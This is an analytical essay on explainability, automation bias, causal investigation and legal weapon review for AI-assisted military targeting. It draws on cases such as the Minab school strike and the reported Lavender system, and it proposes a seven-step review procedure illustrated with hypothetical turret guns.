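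The public still doesn't know the most important facts: who nominated the school, when, whether software ranked it, what the person who approved it had on the screen, or how long they looked at it. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the military's inquiry would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the interviews have taken place and relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence. In July, lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon still had not published them in late September.

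Statistics on civilian harm can't show why any one strike went wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia around the time the military first used Maven there. It found that civilian harm rose and that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but the rise could also have come from more strikes, looser rules or different targets.

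### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known reports of software that proposes targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited a system called the Gospel with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. The Gospel proposes buildings, and a second system, Lavender, reportedly proposed people.

*'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that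 the person was a man. The officers also said the system sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers because they communicated in ways similar to militants.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he is a rescue worker, so this check could not have found the error the officers described.

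The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a program that cross-references sources can still produce a ranked list. What the analysts did matters more, and a military could find that out from its own records. Those records would show how long each analyst spent on a target, which documents they opened and how many proposals they rejected. An analyst who accepted every proposal in 20 seconds and opened nothing can't have examined them independently, whatever the rules required. A high approval rate alone would prove less, because the proposals might have been good.

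Minab and Lavender would also need different kinds of explanation. The reported error at Minab was outdated information about a building, which anyone could have checked against a current photograph. Lavender's score for a person is a prediction from many signals, so there may be no single fact to check. An analyst would need to know which signals raised the score and whether a rescue worker would have had them too.

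### Whether explanations help the person who approves

The obvious remedy is to show the commander why the software chose a target. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 because it expected future soldiers to need explanations to trust AI systems appropriately. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the programme, reports user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part online without supervision.

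Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but whether the explanations improved their decisions depended on the task. Explanations helped most when the task was hard or the AI was wrong, and sometimes hindered people because reading them took effort.

One of the programme's teams tested 124 people on software that had learned to play a simple strategy game. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared groups who saw a heat map of what the software attended to, bars showing the rewards it predicted, both displays, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the software significantly better than the group that saw neither. A designer who had chosen only one display because it looked informative might have gained little.

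Automation bias makes a joint decision harder to explain. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft and then decide whether to change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the result gives armed forces reason to worry that short introductory courses could move people from too little trust in AI to too much.

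Horowitz and Kahn did not test explanations, but an experiment with clinicians did, and it comes closer to the position of an officer with faulty software. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 doctors and other clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was old. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease.

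| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily have been due to chance. Trained professionals mostly failed to use the clue on the screen, which gives reason to doubt that an officer would notice a heat map highlighting a camouflage net instead of a launcher.

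When an AI explains its answers in words, people can become more likely to accept its mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge news headlines. A false AI verdict with a deceptive explanation misled them more than the same verdict alone, although explanations with obvious logical flaws were less convincing.

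These studies differ too much in task and population to yield a single number for a targeting cell, and none of them tested officers under pressure to approve a strike. But they suggest that citing a source is more useful than giving a fluent argument or a heat map, which can persuade an officer without helping her check the claim. For a building like the school, the most useful explanation might be a one-line note that its classification as a base relies on an image more than ten years old. She could then ask for a new photograph.

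If CNN's sources are right, officers had warnings of roughly this kind and proceeded anyway. Even a true and checkable explanation does little if nobody has the time to act on it or the authority to stop the strike. A military could have the software block a target until someone records a new check, whether or not the officer is persuaded by the warning. It would have to accept slower strikes and watch for staff who record checks they haven't done.

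### When one model's output feeds another

A strike is also harder to explain when several models run in sequence, because each may treat the previous model's output as fact. Suppose an image recogniser wrongly labels two bakery vans beside a building as military vehicles, with a score of 0.62. A ranking program receives only the label and moves the building up its list. A language model then writes that "military vehicles are present", and the commander reads this without learning that the label was uncertain. Even accurate explanations of each model's step would not reveal that the vans belonged to a bakery.

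Errors also accumulate. A chain of four models, each right 95% of the time, gives the right result about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) if their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result. The chain can do better if a later model catches earlier mistakes, or worse if a later model wasn't trained on the kinds of mistakes the earlier ones make.

Counting the same evidence twice can make a target seem more certain than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a building is a headquarters, so the odds are 1 to 9. An informant's report is four times as likely if the building is a headquarters as if it isn't, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. If two programs each summarise that report and a third treats the summaries as independent evidence, the third will multiply the odds by four twice. This raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%, with no new evidence. The Patriot batteries in 2003 may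 have reinforced one another's mistake in much the same way.

An investigator can find out which link was responsible by substituting its input or its output and running the rest of the chain again. Consider an invented case in which software nominates the top 50 of 400 buildings, and one of them turns out to be a clinic. An old database entry lists it as a barracks, and the recogniser has mistaken its ambulances for army trucks. The investigator corrects one item at a time:

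| What she corrects | The clinic's rank | Nominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | Yes |
| The vehicle labels | 41 | Yes |
| The database entry | 310 | No |
| Both | 355 | No |

The clinic would not have been nominated without the old entry. The wrong labels raised its rank but were not needed for the nomination. The ranking program worked correctly on false information, so retraining it would be the wrong fix. If the clinic had stayed near the top after the entry and labels were corrected, investigators would have reason to suspect the ranking program.

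The investigator can also test whether a link mattered to what came after it by replacing that link's output. For example, the investigator can set the clinic's rank to 310, leave everything else unchanged and let the language model write its recommendation. If the model still recommends an attack, perhaps because it reads the old database entry directly, then correcting the ranking would not have saved the clinic.

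She can't rerun the decision with the commander, who now knows what happened. She could show the same screen to 80 other officers, half with the old entry and half with the corrected one. If 36 of 40 approve the strike in the first group and 12 of 40 in the second, the old entry raised approvals by 60 percentage points, give or take 17. This estimates how officers in general respond to that screen, but the one who approved the real strike may have had other reasons. Officers in an experiment may also be more careful than they would be on the first day of a war.

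Substitution can miss a cause when the same error appears in several places. If someone copied the entry "barracks" into three databases and the investigator corrects only one, the clinic may stay on the list, and she could wrongly conclude that the entry didn't contribute to the strike. She has to trace where each item came from before she changes anything. The chain of causes may also form a loop. If engineers retrain the ranking program on targets that commanders approved, a hasty approval from last year becomes evidence that similar buildings are good targets. An investigator who starts at the sensor and works forward will miss that approval, because it happened before the sensor took its picture.

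Companies and agencies may own different links, so she would also need permission from each of them to run its software. In the Minab case, the Pentagon presumably controls more of the chain than any outside investigator would. If it kept the software and data as they were on 28 February, its staff could correct the school's entry and see whether the building drops off the target list. They could then restore the original entry, remove Maven's contribution and see whether the remaining evidence is enough to keep the building on the list. The second test would be harder to interpret, because without Maven the planners might have had a shorter list and more time to look at each building.

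## Deciding whether an unexplained system may be used

An investigator can spend months asking questions after a strike, but a weapon reviewer has to decide before anyone uses the weapon, often with good test results and only part of an explanation. Rejecting every weapon that engineers can't fully explain would rule out nearly all trained networks, but if she accepts any weapon with a good score, she may approve the drone that relies on camouflage nets.

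### Whether good results are enough

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, sets out ten questions about whether to use an unexplained system in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). One is whether test results can count as "explaining" what a system does. He points out that a system may reach right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous answers.

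As the example of recognisers A and B showed, test results can't show what caused a system's actions. But a reviewer might still reasonably permit a weapon that nobody can explain, and she might forbid a weapon even if engineers understand it perfectly.

Boothby doesn't settle the question, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. States would set a threshold in national policy for each class of system, based on its function and the consequences of a mistake, and testers would measure whether each system met it. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a system involved in deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, while most other uses of force would need a high or very high score.

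A single scale could hide differences that matter to the reviewer. For example, it might give an eight both to a weapon known to fail once in 1,000 uses, always in fog, and to one that has never failed but has had only 30 trials. The reviewer could forbid using the first in fog, but the second needs more trials. Testing can also never justify a ten, because no number of trials without a failure can show that the failure rate is zero. Requiring a ten for a given decision would therefore amount to banning opaque systems from it, which may well be the right policy for nuclear weapons.

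Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI, and to test for every item. Nobody can know that such a list is complete. For example, the copyright notices in the horse pictures went unnoticed for almost a decade. It would be more achievable to require that the system reliably warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. But the drone that relies on nets would give no warning, because nothing in it is broken.

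The reviewer's decision matters a great deal because, as Boothby says, commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits set by the review. This is fair to commanders, who can't audit a network in the field, but it means that one reviewer's mistake can affect every unit that receives the weapon.

### What the law requires

*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) divides the legal question into two parts. A weapon may be unlawful in itself, for instance because nobody can direct it at a military target. If it isn't, particular uses may still be unlawful. Three rules govern those uses. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires attackers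 to take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

Scott Sullivan, a West Point professor, thinks explanation should be a priority again because people have to make judgements under all three rules. He notes, for example, that a US Navy handbook tells troops to make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian has joined the fighting, which is hard if they don't know which facts the software used. He also cites Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, which makes it doubtful that a program could do the weighing for a person.

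His argument is strongest when software takes over part of the commander's reasoning. If she relied on a program to assess whether an attack was proportionate, she couldn't defend the conclusion without knowing which factors it was based on. The argument is weaker for software that only identifies incoming missiles. A gunner can reasonably expect a shell to land near its target without understanding the physics, because tests have shown that his firing tables are reliable.

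Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, find no explicit ban on opaque AI in the law of armed conflict. The law doesn't require perfect accuracy, and an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. But many of its rules assume that people can foresee what a weapon will do. Kwik and Van Engers therefore argue that a state may be unable to meet all its obligations if it uses a fully opaque system.

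Much depends on what "fully" means. They think it would probably be enough for a commander to know how the surroundings and her instructions affect what the weapon does. Testers can learn much of this by changing one cue at a time, without looking inside the network. A commander might know quite well where the weapon is likely to fail even if an engineer has no idea how it computes a score.

The rules then look roughly like this:

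| Rule | What someone has to show | Does it require an explanation of the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on indiscriminate weapons | Users can direct the weapon at military targets and limit its effects | No, reliable results can be enough if the tests match the intended use |
| Distinction | The user had good grounds to expect strikes only on military targets | No, but she must know when the weapon confuses the two |
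| Proportionality | A person weighed the expected harm against the advantage and can defend the result | Not of a recogniser, but in practice yes if software did the weighing |
| Precautions | People took feasible steps to verify targets and avoid harm | Not by name, though checking the software's reasons may be a feasible step |
| Duty to stop violations | Someone found the cause of a violation and prevented a repetition | Nearly, but withdrawing the weapon is an alternative |

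The last rule comes closest to a duty to explain. Kwik and Van Engers say that after an error, the user must find the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if that is impossible. A state can therefore buy a weapon it can't explain, but it should be ready to stop using it after one serious mistake, perhaps in the middle of a war. Boothby thinks the main difference between machines and people is that people can understand human errors and learn from them, though the Vincennes inquiry suggests he is only partly right.

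The rule about isolated malfunctions also fits software poorly. If one shell has a bad fuse, the next shell is probably fine, but every copy of a recogniser shares its faults. Some lawyers cited by Kwik and Van Engers take the stricter view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility it will behave unforeseeably. Nobody has agreed on a number for "remote", and Kwik and Van Engers urge states to consider one.

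According to the ICRC, a commander using an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. She can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC adds that opaque weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, for example if they keep learning after activation and users can't predict the result.

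The UN talks have also covered how weapons behave. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) endorsed draft provisions that require tests in realistic and variable surroundings and target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". A weapon could meet that standard even if no one could explain how it works, provided people could predict what it would do.

### Handlers, dogs and false confidence

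Nathan Wood also considers predictability most important. In his view, explanations have no value during an unsupervised mission, because nobody is there to read them. Before the mission, engineers could list everything that might influence the weapon, but the list would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. A human supervisor may have only seconds to read an explanation.

Wood worries that explanations could make people overconfident. A soldier who has read sensible explanations from one system may think he can operate another with little training, and officials may treat explainability as a formality. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image recogniser produced two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". This example is a good reason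 to doubt Salmanowitz's suggestion that a weapon might fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. The drone that relies on nets, for instance, could output "launcher detected" as its explanation every time.

Wood compares opaque weapons with the dogs that some armies use in combat. Nobody can find out exactly why a dog did something, but its handler usually knows when it will and won't behave. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but predict that particular dog less well than its handler does. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, each of which calls for a different response. Wood could describe them to a stranger, but the stranger wouldn't know what "faster than usual" meant for Buddy.

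The comparison shows that people can use an opaque agent responsibly, but weapons differ from dogs in ways that matter to the reviewer. A handler usually works near his dog, whereas a drone may be out of radio contact when it picks a target. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know their usual failings, whereas a software update can change a weapon overnight and make last year's experience with it unreliable. Software is easier to get to know in one respect, because what people learn from one copy applies to every other copy of the same version.

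A handler may also be wrong about how well he knows the weapon. This can be tested by having him predict what it will do in recorded scenes. If he gets 97 out of 100 right and an engineer with the heat maps gets 80, Wood is right about that weapon. The test should include unusual scenes, because a handler who has seen launchers only under nets would have no reason to suspect that the nets affected the weapon's behavior.

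Wood has since moved closer to those who want explanations. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) say that commanders should by default not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They treat a commander's judgement as a limited resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. A commander facing more threats than she can judge well might give the system a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and keep her attention for the rest. Strict limits on area and time would partly compensate for uncertainty about how the system works.

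A commander has to know something about a weapon's mistakes to choose useful limits. A two-hour time limit, for example, does not stop a drone from mistakenly attacking covered lorries during those two hours. Wood and Rebera accept that commanders need this knowledge, and say that explainability can help them set limits. Treating judgement as a resource also raises a practical difficulty, because a tired commander has to judge how tired she is. That is a reason for the reviewer to set the main limits in advance.

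### Accuracy against explanation

Engineers often have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to explain. Kwik and Van Engers argue in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) that the law sets minimums for performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once a weapon meets both. According to the Asser Institute (2024), lower performance means more errors, while lower explainability makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

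Suppose a readable recogniser is wrong in 40 of 1,000 attacks and an opaque one in 10. If both meet the minimums, the reviewer should choose the opaque one. If the opaque one falls just short of the minimum for explainability, she has to reject it, and the readable one will make 30 more mistaken attacks. Those extra mistakes are hard to justify to the people they hit, unless the explanations prevent at least as many later, for instance by showing engineers what to fix.

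Medical ethicists have had a similar argument about software that diagnoses patients. Those who put accuracy first point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They add that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a doctor who chooses a less accurate program because she understands it puts her patients at risk, and regulators should restrict each program to tasks for which trials have shown it works.

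Their opponents reply that an accurate program doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may distrust it or misread its output. Some also doubt that readable programs must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even an approximate explanation can help doctors and software reach more accurate decisions together. But the clinicians who saw heat maps from a biased model recovered little of the accuracy they had lost.

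A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put those patients in great danger. Critics of unexplained systems cite this case as a reason to prefer readable models. Those who put accuracy first answer that the network predicted deaths correctly, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

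The defenders' answer is useful to a weapon reviewer because it amounts to a strict operating envelope. But the case for relying on results is weaker for weapons than for drugs. Researchers test a drug on real patients, and they don't face an enemy looking for its weaknesses, as a weapon's users would. Doctors can also follow up their patients, whereas an army may never learn who was in a lorry it struck.

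### A procedure for the reviewer

No existing rule tells the reviewer how to combine all this. One workable procedure would have seven steps, taken in this order:

1. Check whether any use could be lawful. If users can't direct the weapon at military targets, reject it.
2. Ask whether a readable system or a person could do the job as well. If so, reject the opaque weapon, or require a person to approve each target.
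3. Compare the tests with the intended use. They should involve the same software version, similar targets and surroundings, and an opponent who tries to fool the weapon. If they match only in part, narrow the operating envelope to what testers covered or send the weapon back for more trials.
4. Take the highest failure rate that is compatible with the tests and multiply it by the number of decisions the weapon will make. Weigh the harm from each failure and compare the total with a threshold that officials set before the trials. If it is too high, narrow the envelope or send the weapon back.
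5. Look for anything the weapon did that nobody can explain. If a simple limit would have prevented it, add that limit. Otherwise, require human approval of each target or send the weapon back.
6. Test whether trained users can predict what the weapon will do. If they can't, send it back.
7. Check that investigators would have the records to look for the cause of a mistake, and that commanders could manage without the weapon in the meantime. If not, send it back.

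The reviewer approves a weapon that passes every step, but only for one software version and one stated use. If she sends it back, she should name the evidence that would change her mind, so that the manufacturer doesn't just return with more trials of the same kind.

Human approval is a hard condition to make effective. It helps only if the person has enough time, can see something other than the software's conclusion, and rejects bad proposals. Testers can mix false targets with real ones to measure how often the person rejects the false ones.

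### The same record in two weapons

A navy might use a gun turret that picks its targets with a trained recogniser to shoot down missiles approaching its ships. An army might retrain the recogniser on people and use the same turret to guard a base by firing at armed attackers. Trials of one version reveal little about the other, so in this example each has its own trial record, and the two records are equally good.

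In 3,000 trials, neither version fired at anything it shouldn't have. In an exercise with 200 possible targets, each fired one simulated burst at a wrong target. The naval gun fired at a slow survey drone, and the army's gun fired at a soldier carrying a folded camera tripod. Replays reproduced both scores. Attribution assigned about 60% of each score to the target's outline and spread the rest over the background, but no edit the engineers tried would have prevented either burst.

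If the reviewer counts the exercise as 200 more trials, there is one failure in 3,200, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.15%. But the exercise was more like real use than the trials were, and if she counts it alone, one failure in 200 gives a limit of about 2.3%. She can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would be an 18% chance of at least one failure in the exercise, so the result wouldn't be very surprising. If it were 0.01%, the chance would be only 2%.

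The number of decisions matters at least as much. The navy expects its gun to judge about 200 objects a year in automatic mode. About 300 people pass the army's base each day, or roughly 110,000 a year.

| Weapon | Decisions a year | Wrong attacks at 0.15% | Wrong attacks at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gun | 200 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Base guard | 110,000 | About 160 | About 2,600 |

These are upper limits and not forecasts, but they show why a threshold for failures per decision isn't enough.

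The naval gun passes the first two steps. Missiles are military targets, and in simulated attacks the new gun stopped 95 of 100 missiles, compared with 70 for an older gun that follows written rules. Nobody on the ship could approve each shot in the few seconds available. At the fifth step, the unexplained burst has a simple remedy, which is a written rule that blocks fire at anything slower than 200 metres a second. The survey drone was flying at 40 metres a second, and the missiles the navy fears fly at more than 250. The rule would have spared the drone, even though nobody knows why the recogniser selected it.

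The main remaining danger is a fast friendly aircraft, like the Tornado that the Patriot shot down. The reviewer could therefore allow automatic mode only during an attack and in airspace closed to other aircraft, with a supervisor who can stop the gun. These conditions resemble those the ICRC (2016) identified for keeping defensive weapons under control, such as a single task, limits on area and time, and a way for people to switch the weapon off. Testers would have to repeat the trials with the speed rule in place, and the ship would need another defence against slow drones. If those trials go well and the crew can predict what the gun will do, the reviewer can approve it within these limits. The gun's records stay on the ship, and the navy can go back to the older gun if something goes wrong.

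The army's gun fails at the second step. Attackers on foot usually take long enough to reach the base for a soldier watching through a camera to decide whether to fire. Because a human decision is feasible, the army would struggle to argue that it had taken all feasible precautions if it let the gun decide. No simple limit would have saved the soldier with the tripod, either. A rule against firing at people who carry long objects would also protect most attackers. The reviewer should therefore reject the autonomous version. The ICRC goes further and wants states to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, whatever their test results. This is partly because a person's legal protection can change in the moments before a strike, as when a fighter surrenders.

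She might still consider a version in which a soldier approves each target. At a failure rate of 0.15%, the gun would wrongly propose about 160 people a year as targets. If soldiers rejected 90% of these, the gun would still shoot about 16 people a year by mistake. She should therefore reject this version too unless the army also has barriers that keep passers-by away, and trials with false targets show that soldiers can do much better than 90%.

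A full explanation would change little in either case. Engineers might discover that the tripod's legs looked like rifle barrels and correct that fault, but the gun might still fire at a man trying to surrender. On the ship, the speed rule would work whether or not anyone found out why the recogniser had picked out the survey drone.

Explanations matter more for a weapon like the drone that hunts rocket launchers. It attacks only objects, but it operates in a valley where farmers may also put nets over their lorries. Limits on speed, area or time can't distinguish those lorries from launchers, and the enemy may jam the link an officer would need to approve each target. A reviewer who sees only the recogniser's score of 98 out of 100 on the test range might well approve it. If she also knows that it relies on nets, she should send it back for retraining.
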